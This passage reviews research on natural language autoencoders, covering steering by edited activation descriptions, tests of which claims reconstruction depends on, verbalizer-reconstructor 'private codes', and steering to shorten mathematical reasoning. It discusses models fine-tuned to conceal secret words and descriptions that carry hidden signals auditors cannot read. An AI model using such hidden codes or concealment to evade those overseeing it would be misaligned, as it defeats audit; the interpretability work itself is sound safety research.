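A single description contains accidental details that affect Δ, so the researchers sampled five descriptions of the same token, edited each one and averaged the five differences. If the accidental parts of the differences are independent and equally large, averaging shrinks them to about 45% (1/√5) of their usual length without shrinking the part that all five share. The researchers added the average vector at the closing bracket, sampled an answer, and repeated the procedure ten times with new descriptions.

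The edit increased the share of odd answers more than a random vector did, and every answer was still a number. Comparing against a random vector is important here because a number can only be odd or even, so almost any disturbance might switch the model from one to the other. The comparison matters less for the poem, since a random vector is unlikely to produce "mouse".

For this edit to work, the model has to combine "penalized" with "even" to infer that it should choose an odd number. The vector can't produce this result just by promoting the words in the edited description. The result is therefore stronger evidence than the poem that the edit affects something the model uses to choose its answer. Replacing "spider" with "ant" likewise changed the model's answer, even though the answer was not the edited word.

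The experiment is also fragile. Small details, such as the size of the reward in the prompt and tiny numerical differences in how the computer ran the model, greatly changed how often Opus 4.6 gave an even number. The researchers couldn't reproduce the original behaviour through Anthropic's public API. With only ten answers at each strength, the standard error of the share of odd ones can also be as high as 16 percentage points.

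The user requested an odd number, which is also what the model gives when there is no reward, so an edit that only erased the reward rule would have the same effect as one that turned it into a penalty. Comparing the edit with a random vector doesn't settle which happened, because a random vector may be much worse at erasing the rule than one built from sentences about rewards.

### A changed belief or an added instruction

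Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take the reward result as evidence that the description captures a belief the model holds before it chooses a number. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue for a weaker conclusion, because adding the vector may work much like telling the model in the prompt that even numbers bring a penalty. The experiment would then show that the edited state influences the choice of number, but not whether that state is a belief, a record of the instructions or a tendency toward certain answers, since all three would respond to the edit in the same way.

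The way the vector is computed supports their caution. The reconstructor receives only the two texts, so the activation h affects the edit only through the verbalizer's description and the length that α multiplies. If the verbalizer invented a statement about a reward for a prompt that had no reward rule, someone could still change "rewarded" to "penalized", and the resulting vector might change the model's answer. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the original statement was true of the activation.

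In the reward experiment, the prompt contains the rule, so it is not surprising that the model has some record of it. An auditor who reads about a hidden motive can't confirm it by checking the prompt. It would be useful to add the same vector to a prompt without any reward rule. If the vector had the same effect there, it would probably be supplying new information rather than altering something already present.

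Another comparison would build the vector from two sentences that someone made up without consulting any activation. Vitenko, who reuses such edits over whole mathematical solutions, acknowledges not testing whether the activation's own description is necessary. The made-up sentences should probably imitate the verbalizer's style, because a direction from text that the verbalizer would never write might fail for that reason alone. In an informal trial described in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, a post for the interpretability platform Neuronpedia, Lin and Chanin (2026) gave a reconstructor the short labels of sparse autoencoder features, and the resulting vectors almost always matched the features' own directions poorly.

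Šekrst and Geld also object to using reconstruction as evidence that a description is correct. A good reconstruction shows that the text identifies the activation, but not that it explains what the activation does. They imagine a description that links an activation to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately" and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The list of words may be all the reconstructor needs to find the right activation. If so, deleting the remark about bad news would leave the score unchanged, and replacing it with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only as far as the new words shifted the reconstructed vector.

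Denamganaï measured a version of this gap by using a released NLA's own reconstructor to test which of two descriptions fitted an activation better. The correct description fitted better than one from another conversation in all 320 comparisons. Against a copy of itself with one claim made false, it fitted better only 60.2% of the time, which is not clearly better than guessing given 35 comparisons and a standard error of 6.7 points. The false claims concerned only the text of the conversation, which anyone can check. True and false claims about the model's reasoning may be even harder to tell apart.

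Šekrst and Geld themselves recommend editing as a test that reconstruction alone does not provide. They suggest changing a claim in the description about what a state does, then comparing the reconstructions from before and after the edit. If the vector stays the same, the FVE does not support the claim, and readers should treat it as unverified. If the vector changes, researchers can steer the model with the difference and see whether its behavior matches the claim. The two sides largely agree on the method but differ over how much a success proves.

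The experiments test only whether the vector for a particular change of wording has the expected effect at one token and one layer. It did about half the time for the poem, and the reward edit also moved answers in the expected direction. A failure is harder to interpret, because the cause could be the description, the reconstructor, or the choice of token, layer or strength.

To find out whether the model uses "even is penalized" according to its meaning, researchers would have to keep the edit and change the question, as Shih and colleagues did when they changed the next move. The table shows the answers we would expect under each of three possible effects of the reward edit.

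| Question after the edit | The model uses the penalty | The edit erases the reward rule | The edit only favours odd numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give an odd number | Odd | Odd | Odd |
| Give an even number | Often odd, to avoid the penalty | Even | Often odd |
| Which numbers bring a reward or a penalty? | Even numbers bring a penalty | There is no such rule | Even numbers bring a reward |

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' experiment corresponds to the first row, where all three effects lead to the same answer. The other two rows would distinguish the effects, but the model's answers might be less consistent because it can still read the original rule in its prompt. Even if the model gave every answer in the first column, it could be treating the vector as an added instruction, so researchers would still need the comparison with a prompt that contains no reward rule.

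## Which words in a description the reconstruction depends on

Editing a description can affect the model only if the reconstructor produces a different vector from the new words. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) tested this one claim at a time, much as Šekrst and Geld recommend. In one released NLA, very few specific claims noticeably affected the reconstruction. Editing a single claim may therefore change words that have little effect on the vector.

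### Flipping one claim at a time

The NLA in Dingeto's test describes activations from layer 20 of Qwen-2.5-7B. A language model takes one specific claim in a description and replaces it with a false alternative, leaving the rest alone. The reconstructor then reads both versions, and Dingeto measures the drop

r(z) − r(z′)

where z is the original text, z′ is the changed text, and r is a similarity score. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and one that is no closer than it would typically be to an unrelated activation scores 0. Dingeto calls a claim grounded if flipping it lowers the score by more than a set threshold.

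On ordinary web text, the descriptions scored 0.84, but only 2.1% of 1,517 specific claims were grounded at a threshold of 0.05. The share was 4.2% at a threshold of 0.02 and 1.6% at 0.10. Noise didn't require a threshold as high as 0.05, since 95% of the flips used to estimate the noise changed the score by less than 0.017.

The result depends heavily on edits that change only the claim. The first language model Dingeto tried made valid edits only 68% of the time. Most of its invalid edits also rewrote surrounding words, which made about seven times as many claims look grounded. Dingeto switched to a model whose edits were valid 99% of the time. People who edit descriptions to steer a model face the same problem, because an edit may work because of other words that changed along with the claim.

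The 2% figure is a lower bound. When Dingeto used reconstruction to look for a topic known to be in the activation, it identified the topic only 28% of the time. If the flip test misses grounded claims at the same rate, the true share would be about 7.5% (2.1% divided by 0.28), but this is only a rough guide because the two tests differ so much.

Repetition in a description could also hide some of what the reconstruction depends on. If three phrases mention Korea, changing one leaves the other two in place. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed every mention of the rabbit in their poem experiment, so their edit could have moved the reconstruction a long way even if no single mention was grounded.

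Many specific facts may be missing from the activation. A linear probe recovered the general topic of a text from one activation with 18% accuracy after correcting for chance, but specific facts with 6%. The verbalizer seems to produce plausible details in place of the missing facts. In the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6, about 64% of claims about a text's theme were right, versus 28% of those about named people or things and 24% of those about finer details.

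### The gist and the last token

To find out what the reconstruction does depend on, Dingeto changed whole descriptions in several ways:

| Change to the description | Reconstruction score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 |
| Replace words with synonyms | 0.70 |
| Hide function words, such as "the" and "of" | 0.72 |
| Shuffle the words | 0.32 |
| Hide content words | 0.04 |

This agrees with Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' finding that paraphrasing a description or translating it into French makes the reconstruction only slightly worse. A paraphrase keeps all the claims, while a flip changes one of them, so the reconstructor can rely on the ordinary meaning of a description as a whole and still respond very little to any one fact in it.

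Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also deleted claims one at a time. Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim related to the text harmed it more than deleting an unrelated false claim. These differences held on average but were noisy in individual descriptions, so the reconstructor is only a weak check on any particular claim.

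The reconstruction depends most on the part of the description about the last token. NLAs for open models typically write three paragraphs, and the third discusses the token whose activation they are describing. In *some observations about nla explanations*, a post from May 2026, removing the third paragraph severely damaged the reconstruction, while removing both of the first two made little difference. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that, for Qwen3-8B, a reconstructor that read only the last 12 tokens of the original text, with no description, reached an FVE of 0.64.

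Even descriptions that are almost entirely false can score well. One group of researchers trained an NLA on Qwen2.5-7B after changing its warm start, the stage in which the verbalizer learns to imitate summaries written by Claude. They asked Claude to write false statements loosely related to each text. For an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from fishing villages in 14th-century Portugal. But Claude nearly always gave the last word of the text correctly, in this case "wheat".

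These false summaries were initially much less useful. A reconstructor trained on them reached an FVE of 0.33, compared with 0.61 for ordinary summaries. Reinforcement learning then closed most of the gap:

| Warm start | FVE after training | Claims judged plausible |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summaries | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| False summaries | 0.68 | 0.7% |
| Only the paragraph about the last token | 0.67 | Not reported |

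"Plausible" here means that a language model judged the claim to be true of the text. Nobody can check directly whether a claim is true of the computation. Of the claims from the false start, 99.3% were implausible, as were most claims from the ordinary start. Reinforcement learning lowered the ordinary NLA's share of plausible claims from 21% to 7.6% while its reconstructions improved.

Training removes words useless for reconstruction. When the researchers added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every summary, the verbalizer stopped writing it within 100 of about 780 training steps. A sentence repeated in every description gives the reconstructor no information about a particular activation, and it uses up some of the 150 tokens allowed. A false statement can survive if it varies with the text in a way the reconstructor can learn.

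The researchers suggest two possible explanations for why the false-start NLA scores so well. The few true parts, especially the last word, might be enough. Or the false statements might be related to the text systematically enough for the reconstructor to work backwards from them. The result from the last-token paragraph supports the first explanation but doesn't exclude the second.

### False words that carry information

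Dingeto tested the second possibility with short artificial stories, where the true content of every activation is known. Each story names a person, a place and an object, and later an activity and something the person finds. Dingeto trained small language models on these stories and read the activation after the object but before the activity, so it can contain the last two items only if the model predicts them.

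In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass, but an NLA trained in the standard way described the story's activation as Mia at a market with a mirror. The table shows how far the score fell when Dingeto replaced each word in the description with another of the same kind.

| Word in the description | True? | Drop in score |
|---|---|---|
| Mia | Yes | 0.01 |
| market | No | 0.10 |
| mirror | No | 0.11 |
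| paint (activity) | No | 0.14 |
| shell (thing found) | No | 0.00 |

The description scored 0.94, although the reconstruction depended on three false words and hardly at all on the only true one. Dingeto calls this kind of false wording a private code. For example, the verbalizer might write "market" whenever the activation has some property that the reconstructor has learned to associate with "market", regardless of the word's usual meaning.

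Private codes can make an accurate edit harmful. If the reconstructor relies on "market" as a code, correcting it to "forest" may make the reconstruction worse. Leakage in concept scores caused the same problem, because correcting "fur" to its true value could make a model mistake a dog for a cat.

All five of Dingeto's standard training runs developed codes. To check that the codes were private, Dingeto trained a second, independent reconstructor that had never seen the first pair's descriptions. Between 53% and 89% of the code words were grounded with the original reconstructor, compared with 8% to 23% with the independent one. True claims remained grounded with the independent reconstructor, so it could use those claims but not the code.

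Paraphrasing might miss such a code. If "market" stands for a forest, "a place where people buy and sell" or the French word "marché" might carry the same signal. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tests are good evidence against codes hidden in exact wording or the order of bullet points, but weaker evidence against a false statement with a private meaning. An independent reconstructor tests for private meanings more directly. Dingeto doesn't attribute the released Qwen NLA's ungrounded details to codes, and those details seem to be mostly absent from the activation.

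### Training the model to keep facts readable

Dingeto tried rewarding the released NLA's verbalizer for grounded claims. The reward went up because the verbalizer restructured its sentences, but the share of grounded claims did not. Dingeto's alternative, RECAP (Readable Encodings via Co-trained Auxiliary Predictors), trains the target model instead. It adds small linear predictors that must read chosen facts from the activation, and minimises

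language-modelling loss + w × prediction loss for the chosen facts

where w sets the importance of keeping the facts readable. Dingeto trains the NLA afterwards, from scratch.

On the artificial stories, the new NLAs stated the chosen facts correctly nearly every time, flipping those facts lowered the score, and no run developed codes. For the story about Mia, the description now included the forest and the compass, and changing any of the three known facts lowered the score by about 0.33. The description still included an invented detail about what Mia finds, but the reconstruction did not depend on it.

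Dingeto then continued training Pythia-160M, a small model already trained on ordinary text, and chose 64 common content words to keep readable. Prediction loss rose by 0.010 nats, which was too small to distinguish from zero. An increase of that size lowers the typical probability of the correct next token by about 1%. A fresh NLA's statements about which words had recently appeared were true 44% of the time, compared with 6% for a control model. Most of the fresh NLA's statements were still false, although a probe could read the same words from the activation much more reliably.

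The probe is more useful than the description for catching false claims. Dingeto replaced true words in descriptions with false ones, choosing each false word to keep the reconstruction score as high as possible. This removed about 87% of the score penalty a random false word would cause, which made the score nearly useless for detecting false words. The probe still ranked true words above false ones 95% of the time in the RECAP model, compared with 51% in the control. For words outside the chosen list, RECAP gave no advantage.

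RECAP has two drawbacks for someone who wants to edit an existing model. It requires changing the model, and most of the added readability disappeared within 250 steps of further training without the extra predictors. Readable facts may also have little influence on behaviour. When Dingeto replaced the activation that held them, the model's behaviour barely changed (an effect of about 0.003).

### How rescaling can amplify the wrong words

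The low share of grounded claims matters for steering because the edit formula rescales Δ, the difference between the two reconstructions, to a chosen length. In an invented example, Δ has only two parts, the intended change in meaning and a change caused by incidental wording, such as a slightly more formal tone. The activation has length 100 and α is 0.5, so every edit has length 50.

| | Intended meaning | Incidental wording | Length |
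|---|---|---|---|
| Claim the reconstructor uses: Δ | 10 | 1 | 10.05 |
| The same Δ after rescaling | 49.8 | 5.0 | 50 |
| Claim the reconstructor ignores: Δ | 0.1 | 1 | 1.005 |
| The same Δ after rescaling | 5.0 | 49.8 | 50 |

The incidental wording has the same small effect on both reconstructions. In the first case, this effect remains a minor part of the edit. In the second, rescaling multiplies it by about 50, so it determines almost all of the edit's direction. The model may then change its behaviour for reasons unrelated to the claim the researcher edited.

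Averaging over several descriptions helps, but the five used in the reward experiment may be too few. They would reduce the incidental part from 1 to only about 0.45, which is still more than four times the intended part of 0.1. The two parts would be equal with 100 descriptions.

Comparing the edit with a random vector doesn't rule out an effect from incidental wording, because a change in wording can produce a direction that the model responds to more strongly than a random one. A better control would reword the description without changing the claim, then rescale the resulting change in the reconstruction to the length of the edit vector. If this control changes the model's behaviour as much as the edit does, the researcher has no evidence that the claim was responsible.

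Editing an ungrounded claim doesn't always give a short Δ. Suppose the real activation is (10, 0), the original text reconstructs to (8, 2), and the edited text reconstructs to (8, −2). Both reconstructions are equally far from the real activation, so the claim counts as ungrounded under a flip test. But Δ, the edited reconstruction minus the original one, is (0, −4), which is not especially small. Researchers who plan to steer therefore need to measure the length and direction of Δ as well as the change in score.

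None of these audits measures what the target model does. A grounded claim affects the reconstructor, but later layers of the target may not use that part of the activation. The target may also use information that the description omits. Dingeto found that true facts missing from the Qwen NLA's descriptions were more visible in the model's next-token predictions at later layers. For a sample of false claims, the true word was among the 50 highest-scoring tokens 0.6% of the time at the layer the NLA reads, and 10.1% of the time six layers later. Only steering the model and observing its answers can show whether an edit affects behaviour.

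### Rewarding accurate descriptions

False claims arise partly from what training rewards, so one remedy is to reward true ones. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* tests this on NLAs that had already trained for 500 steps. The researchers trained them for 50 more steps, adding a weighted accuracy score to the usual reward for reconstruction. A language model assigned each description a score from 1 to 9 after comparing it with the text before the chosen token and with several likely continuations.

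The descriptions became substantially more accurate about the text, and most other abilities stayed about the same. Using the accuracy reward throughout training worked less well because the verbalizer learned to avoid mistakes by being vague. For example, one passage announced a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The ordinary NLA placed the event at UC Berkeley and Loyola Chicago, while the NLA trained with the reward throughout called it an academic event, "likely" in a university setting. The second description is more accurate, but it gives an editor fewer specific statements to change.

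After the accuracy training, however, the NLA was less likely to mention a concept that researchers had injected into the model's activations with a steering vector. This may be because the judge checks claims against the text. An injected concept is in the activation but not in the text, so a verbalizer that reports it correctly may lose reward. This would be a serious side effect for anyone using the description to check whether an edit worked.

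The judge also ignores claims it can't check, including those about the model's inner state. The reward therefore doesn't directly encourage truthfulness about motives or suspicions, which safety testers often care about most. It doesn't require the reconstructor to use the true claims either, so a more accurate description could still be hard to edit.

Training for longer does not reliably solve this problem. The earlier results on maths problems and the age of books showed that descriptions can lose useful information while reconstruction improves. The researchers suggest that short descriptions drop some facts that contribute too little to reconstruction. Other information, such as a secret word that a model had learned to conceal, appeared increasingly often for most of the training.

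### Putting the difference between two activations into words

Editing a description turns a difference between two texts into a vector. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) does the reverse, using verbalizers to describe differences between activations. It uses the NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released for four open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

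They began with analogies such as "man is to king as woman is to queen". They computed

h(king) − h(man) + h(woman)

and checked whether the verbalizer mentioned "queen". Across about 30,000 analogies of many kinds, its descriptions named the right word 80% to 87% of the time and almost never mentioned the word they had subtracted. The third word alone doesn't explain this. When the description of its activation never mentioned the answer, the combined vector still produced the answer 77% to 82% of the time. The verbalizers therefore respond to both the direction and the sign of a change, at least for simple relations between words.

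The researchers then compared models with fine-tuned versions of themselves. Each of 20 versions had learned to conceal a different secret word. The researchers subtracted the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's activation at the same token and gave the difference to the verbalizer. For most versions, at least one of four descriptions named the secret word at some token position, even though the prompts never mentioned it. The best positions came before the user's message, so the fine-tuned model didn't have to write anything for the verbalizer to name the word.

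Difference vectors are probably off-distribution for a verbalizer, because subtraction removes whatever all of a model's activations have in common. Blasi Núñez and colleagues therefore trained two of the verbalizers further on difference vectors, with a bonus for naming the right word. On secret words not used in training, the share of descriptions that named the word rose from 9.2% to 35.8% for Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 5.9% to 10.0% for Gemma-3-12B.

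Before adding Δ to a model, a researcher could check the edit the same way, by using the verbalizer to describe Δ. A description about penalties would suggest that changing "rewarded" to "penalized" had produced roughly the intended direction, while one about formal writing would suggest that incidental wording had mostly determined it. The description would not show how short Δ originally was, because the verbalizer receives every vector at the same length. The verbalizer might also share a private code with the reconstructor that produced Δ, so one from a separate training run would be a better choice.

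## Editing descriptions to shorten mathematical reasoning

The rhyme and reward experiments each edited one token in one prompt. Vitenko tested whether an edited description could also reduce needless checking when a model works through long mathematical problems. Vitenko built a vector from one solution and used it to steer the solutions to many other problems.

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and they often interrupt it with "Wait" to check a result. To find out how often this helps, Vitenko made Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, state its current answer before and after each of 43,539 such checks. Only 1.8% of the checks turned a wrong answer into a right one. About 41% left a right answer unchanged, and 56% left a wrong answer wrong.

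Steering can shorten mathematical reasoning without an NLA. *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression* (Azizi and Baghaei Potraghloo, 2025) built a steering vector from 50 pairs of wordy and concise solutions, and it shortened the reasoning by up to 67% without losing accuracy. Vitenko's method, VERS, builds the vector from a change of wording instead of contrasting examples.

### Replacing a prediction of doubt

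Vitenko trained an NLA on layer 20 of Qwen3-1.7B. The last paragraph of each description predicts what the model will write next, and these predictions are somewhat informative. The word "Wait" appeared in 44% of descriptions taken at paragraph breaks right before the model wrote "Wait", compared with 2% at breaks before an ordinary step.

The "continue edit" replaces this last paragraph with a fixed prediction that the model will continue the derivation, for example with "Therefore, the total is calculated as follows." The "doubt edit" instead inserts a prediction of "Wait, let me double-check that." Both edits leave the other paragraphs unchanged, and the reconstructor converts the change in text into a vector in the usual way.

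At one break, for instance, the model had just calculated an area of 624 where the problem gave 288. The description correctly mentioned a contradiction, but it also quoted a sentence that wasn't in the solution. Its last paragraph predicted more doubt, and the continue edit replaced that with the line about calculating the total. The doubt was justified here, so the continue edit doesn't target only needless checks.

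### One edit at one paragraph break

Vitenko first tested single edits at two paragraph breaks in each of 200 correct solutions, one before an ordinary paragraph and one right before "Wait". At each break, Vitenko edited the description of the activation and added the resulting vector once, at a strength α of 0.25, and the model then wrote 60 more tokens. The table shows how often the next paragraph began with doubt, meaning its first sentence contained one of 13 English expressions such as "Wait", "But" or "Let me verify".

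| Position of the break | No edit | Random vector of equal length | Doubt edit | Continue edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before an ordinary paragraph | 8.8% | 6.5% | 35.1% | 6.5% |
| Before "Wait" | 96.5% | 94.1% | 96.7% | 74.2% |

The doubt edit had a clear effect at ordinary breaks, and so did the continue edit before "Wait". The other two combinations are uninformative, because there was little doubt for the continue edit to remove at ordinary breaks and hardly any room for the doubt edit to add more before "Wait". Even where the edits worked, they changed only a minority of the continuations.

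The test needs a small edit strength because at larger strengths even the control edits suppressed doubt, so a fall in doubt would not show that the model was responding to the edit's meaning. Vitenko steers whole solutions in this model at α = 1, four times the strength at which single edits had effects that matched their meaning. The test therefore can't establish whether the model responds to the meaning of the edits when whole solutions are steered at that strength.

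The 96.5% rate without an edit may also be unusual. In *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhuang, Yoo and colleagues (2026) searched a 1.5-billion-parameter model's solutions for paragraphs with words such as "wait" and "verify". At 93.3% of the 541 places they found, restarting the model just before the paragraph did not reliably lead to another check. The two studies used different models and search rules, but a "wait" in a finished solution may still have been only one of several ways the model could have continued. Anyone repeating Vitenko's test on another model should therefore first measure how often the doubt recurs.

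### One direction for whole solutions

To steer whole solutions, Vitenko applied the continue edit at 35 breaks before doubt, all in one correct solution to a competition geometry problem. If Δᵢ is the difference between the two reconstructions at break i, the direction N is the average of

Δᵢ/‖Δᵢ‖

over the 35 breaks, rescaled to length 1. On a new problem, VERS adds N to the activation at every paragraph break after the first 256 tokens, scaled to α times the activation's length. It does this whether or not the model is about to doubt itself. The verbalizer and the reconstructor are not needed at this stage.

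Vitenko compared VERS with prompting the model to solve the problem concisely and with a direction built without an NLA. This direction is the average activation before ordinary paragraphs minus the average before "Wait", taken from 297 solutions. The table gives results for the 1,319 test questions of GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and for the harder MATH-500, with accuracy changes in percentage points.

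| Method | GSM8K: tokens saved | Accuracy change | MATH-500: tokens saved | Accuracy change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERS | 45.8% | −0.82 | 31.3% | −3.05 |
| Request for concision | 34.9% | −0.09 | 23.9% | −1.75 |
| Direction built without an NLA | Not tested | Not tested | 20.1% | −1.45 |

Adding random vectors of the same magnitude made the MATH-500 solutions 5% to 8% longer, so the reduction in length doesn't come from adding just any large vector.

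VERS saved the most tokens but also lost the most accuracy. On MATH-500, it led to about 15 more wrong answers in 500. For each point of accuracy lost, it saved about 10% of the tokens, while the other two methods saved about 14%. The plain request is a strong alternative, especially since it needs no access to activations. On the 322 GSM8K questions that were harder for the model, the plain request raised accuracy by 2.64 points, while VERS left it about the same.

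Full strength was probably too high for MATH problems. Vitenko chose it using development questions that came almost entirely from GSM8K. On 400 other MATH problems, halving the strength reduced the accuracy loss from 3.12 to 1.62 points, while the saving fell only from 32.2% to 29.8%. At α = 0.25, the strength used in the single-edit test, VERS saved 24.0% on the development questions, about half its full-strength saving there.

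Changes in accuracy also depend on how long a model's answers can be. When Zhuang and colleagues steered their model away from reflection, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 60.8% to 78.4%. But they allowed only 4,096 tokens per answer, compared with Vitenko's 32,768, so part of the gain may have come from solutions that would otherwise have been cut off.

### How the edit affects the rest of a solution

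A typical solution receives about 36 edits, which could build up and damage the model. To check this, Vitenko ran 789 steered solutions through the model again, token for token, with and without the edits. The token right after an edited break was typically 793 times as probable with the edit as without it. The typical ratio for all other tokens was 1, and the probabilities of 99.1% of them changed by less than 20%.

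The edit therefore works mainly by changing how the next paragraph opens. The rest of the solution then follows from the text already written, much as later steps in Shih and colleagues' task could take the new state from the text. Vitenko did not test whether writing "Therefore" at the same breaks would work as well.

The closest comparison is a ban on starting a paragraph at those breaks with words such as "Wait" or "But". On the 400 MATH problems, the ban saved 24.8% of tokens and lowered accuracy by 2.62 points. Half-strength VERS saved more tokens and was more accurate, although the difference in accuracy could be due to chance. On a problem about the area of an ellipse, the model with the ban kept checking its answer in Chinese, which suggests why a ban may save less. Half-strength VERS left one check, which contained none of the listed expressions, and the English word count missed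 the checks in both outputs.

VERS also does more than remove doubtful openings. In a test on 150 questions, VERS and the direction built without an NLA each removed about 90% of the doubt paragraphs, but VERS cut the median length of the working by 55%, compared with 27% for the other direction.

Stopping early also saves tokens. DEER, a published method that asks for trial answers and stops once the model is confident in one, saved 37.6% on the 400 MATH problems but lowered accuracy by 2.94 points. Reasoning can still be useful after the model appears to have settled on an answer. On 387 development questions, Vitenko let the model work until it had given the same answer four times in a row. Returning that answer immediately was 13.7 points less accurate than letting the model continue. Continuing with VERS cut the remaining reasoning by 75% and changed accuracy by −0.3 points (95% interval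 −3.2 to +2.7).

### Larger models and harder problems

Training an NLA for a large model takes a lot of compute, so Vitenko reused the direction from the 1.7-billion-parameter model. Vitenko ran the same text through both models, fitted a linear map from the small model's activations to the large model's, and applied the map to N. Vitenko then tuned α for each model on development questions. The table shows the results on the 400 MATH problems and on 128 mathematics competition problems.

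| Qwen3 model | α | MATH: tokens saved | Accuracy change | Competitions: tokens saved | Accuracy change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 1 | 30.2% | −2.1 | 14.1% | −7.0 |
| 8B | 0.75 | 31.9% | −0.1 | 11.1% | −3.2 |
| 30B | 0.75 | 30.2% | −0.6 | 11.6% | −5.4 |
| 235B | 1.5 | 35.1% | −0.8 | 22.5% | −5.6 |

The savings on MATH carry over well to the larger models. Random directions sent through the same maps made solutions longer, so the maps alone don't explain the savings. Directions built from the larger models' own activations without an NLA saved somewhat less, 26.7% in the 8B model and 25.9% in the 30B model. Accuracy losses were small, but this is limited evidence that steering preserves accuracy, because the larger models already solved 98% to 99% of these problems without it.

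The 8B model can also learn the shorter style. After Vitenko fine-tuned it on its own steered solutions, it used 33.2% fewer tokens on 1,000 MATH problems without steering, and its accuracy fell by 0.85 points. Fine-tuning on the shortest of its ordinary solutions barely shortened its working.

This kind of control doesn't require an NLA. *Reflection Steering* (Hu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) also started from a difference between average activations, but removed the part of it along the model's average activation during reasoning. It then shrank each activation's component along the remaining direction, so activations with a small component hardly changed. In the 30B model, this cut thinking tokens on MATH-500 by 21.8% and lowered accuracy by 0.1 points. VERS cut more tokens in the same model, but on different problems and with a slightly larger loss of accuracy.

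On competition problems, VERS saves fewer tokens and lowers accuracy by 3 to 7 points at every model size. Difficulty also matters within MATH-500, where the 1.7B model's accuracy did not change on the easiest of the five levels but fell by 8.2 points on the hardest. The 134 problems at that level account for about 72% of the total loss. *When2Think* (2026) calls token savings an "efficiency tax" when they come from removing reasoning that harder problems need. Its method, which learns how much reasoning to give each problem, used 27.9% fewer tokens on the 2024 AIME competition and raised accuracy from 46% to 56%, so shortening the reasoning does not always lower accuracy.

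VERS may remove necessary checks, but Vitenko cautions that steering could also do harm in other ways. At full strength, the 1.7B model switched into Chinese in 37% of its solutions to competition problems, which suggests that steering disrupted more than the model's checking. Excessive strength doesn't fully explain the harm, because accuracy still fell by 5.6 points at half strength. The other methods Vitenko tried on these problems, including DEER and the word ban, were also less accurate than no steering, though some of their losses were small enough to be due to chance.

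### A doubt edit that adds no doubt

The doubt edit did not clearly add doubt, even if the continue edit removes it. Vitenko built a second direction, P, from the same 35 descriptions, this time inserting the prediction of "Wait, let me double-check that." On 400 development questions, P made solutions 3% to 15% longer but did not clearly change the number of doubt paragraphs at any of three strengths.

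Subtracting the first direction, N, at α = 0.25 raised the number of doubt paragraphs per solution from 28.7 to 53.2. At α = 1 the number reached 223, and 55% of solutions hit the token limit. Edits at these breaks can therefore push the model toward doubt, so the problem must lie in how Vitenko built P.

A likely cause is that the original descriptions already predicted doubt. Suppose a reconstruction contains a number for doubt, which is 8 under the original description. The continue edit lowers it to 0, a change of −8. The doubt edit replaces one prediction of doubt with another, so the number stays near 8 and the change is close to 0. The remaining difference between the original and edited reconstructions comes mostly from incidental wording, and rescaling amplifies it.

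The measurements fit this account. The doubt edit moved the reconstruction less than the continue edit did (an average length of 200, compared with 288), and its differences were less consistent across breaks. P and N were almost at right angles, with a cosine of 0.022, whereas opposite directions would have a cosine of −1. The single doubt edit had worked at ordinary breaks, where the description usually predicted a next step. Building P from those breaks would test this explanation directly.

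The effect of editing a description depends on both the new text and the text it replaces, so the same sentence about double-checking can add doubt at one break and do almost nothing at another.

### Trying to spare the useful checks

Vitenko tried two ways to remove needless checks and keep the useful ones. The first built the direction only from breaks before checks that had left a correct answer unchanged. This made almost no difference. The directions from needless checks, useful checks and all checks had pairwise cosines of 0.98 to 0.99. On 400 hard MATH problems, the direction from needless checks lowered accuracy by 3.7 points, compared with 3.3 for N.

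The second was a gate that switches steering off when a useful check seems to be coming. A probe on the layer-20 activations predicted such checks with an AUC of 0.84, but useful checks are too rare for that accuracy to make a good gate. Only about 5 in 1,000 paragraph breaks come right before a useful check. The gate fires at 100 of the 1,000 and catches about 2 of those 5, so about 98 of its 100 firings are false alarms.

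Each time it fires, the gate also leaves the next three breaks unsteered, and a whole run of checks can follow. Vitenko compared it with skipping the same share of breaks at random:

| | Useful checks per solution | Needless checks per solution | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.74 | 21.1 | None |
| Random skipping | 0.24 | 2.9 | 29.5% |
| Gate | 0.48 | 7.6 | 20.1% |

The gate preserved twice as many useful checks as random skipping, but its measured accuracy was 1.0 point lower, a difference that could be due to chance. The labels are rough. A check that leaves the answer unchanged may still prevent a later mistake, and the gate ignores checks that start and end with a wrong answer, which are the majority. These results rule out two simple designs, but one based on a better definition of a useful check might still work.

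### Whether the verbalizer is needed

The shorter reasoning shows that the reconstructor can turn a change of wording into an effective direction, but not that the verbalizer described the activations correctly or that building the direction requires its descriptions.

This NLA reconstructs activations from mathematical reasoning much less accurately than those from web pages and chats, with an FVE of 0.30 instead of 0.63. At 0.30, the error is typically about 84% as large as an activation's distance from the average. VERS can still work because errors common to both reconstructions cancel when one is subtracted from the other.

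The direction also depends more on the replacement sentence than on the activations. Directions built from 1, 40 and 297 solutions were nearly the same, with cosines from 0.93 to 0.999. When Vitenko rebuilt the direction from the 8B model's own activations, translated so that the small NLA could describe them, it had a cosine of 0.958 with N after mapping. But five paraphrases of the continue template gave directions with a mean cosine of only 0.754, an angle of about 41 degrees.

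If the five directions share one component and otherwise differ in unrelated ways, about a quarter of each direction's squared length comes from its particular wording. Averaging over 35 breaks doesn't remove the effect of wording, because the same template appears at every break. Vitenko responded by keeping the wording fixed, so it is unclear how much the savings would change with a different wording.

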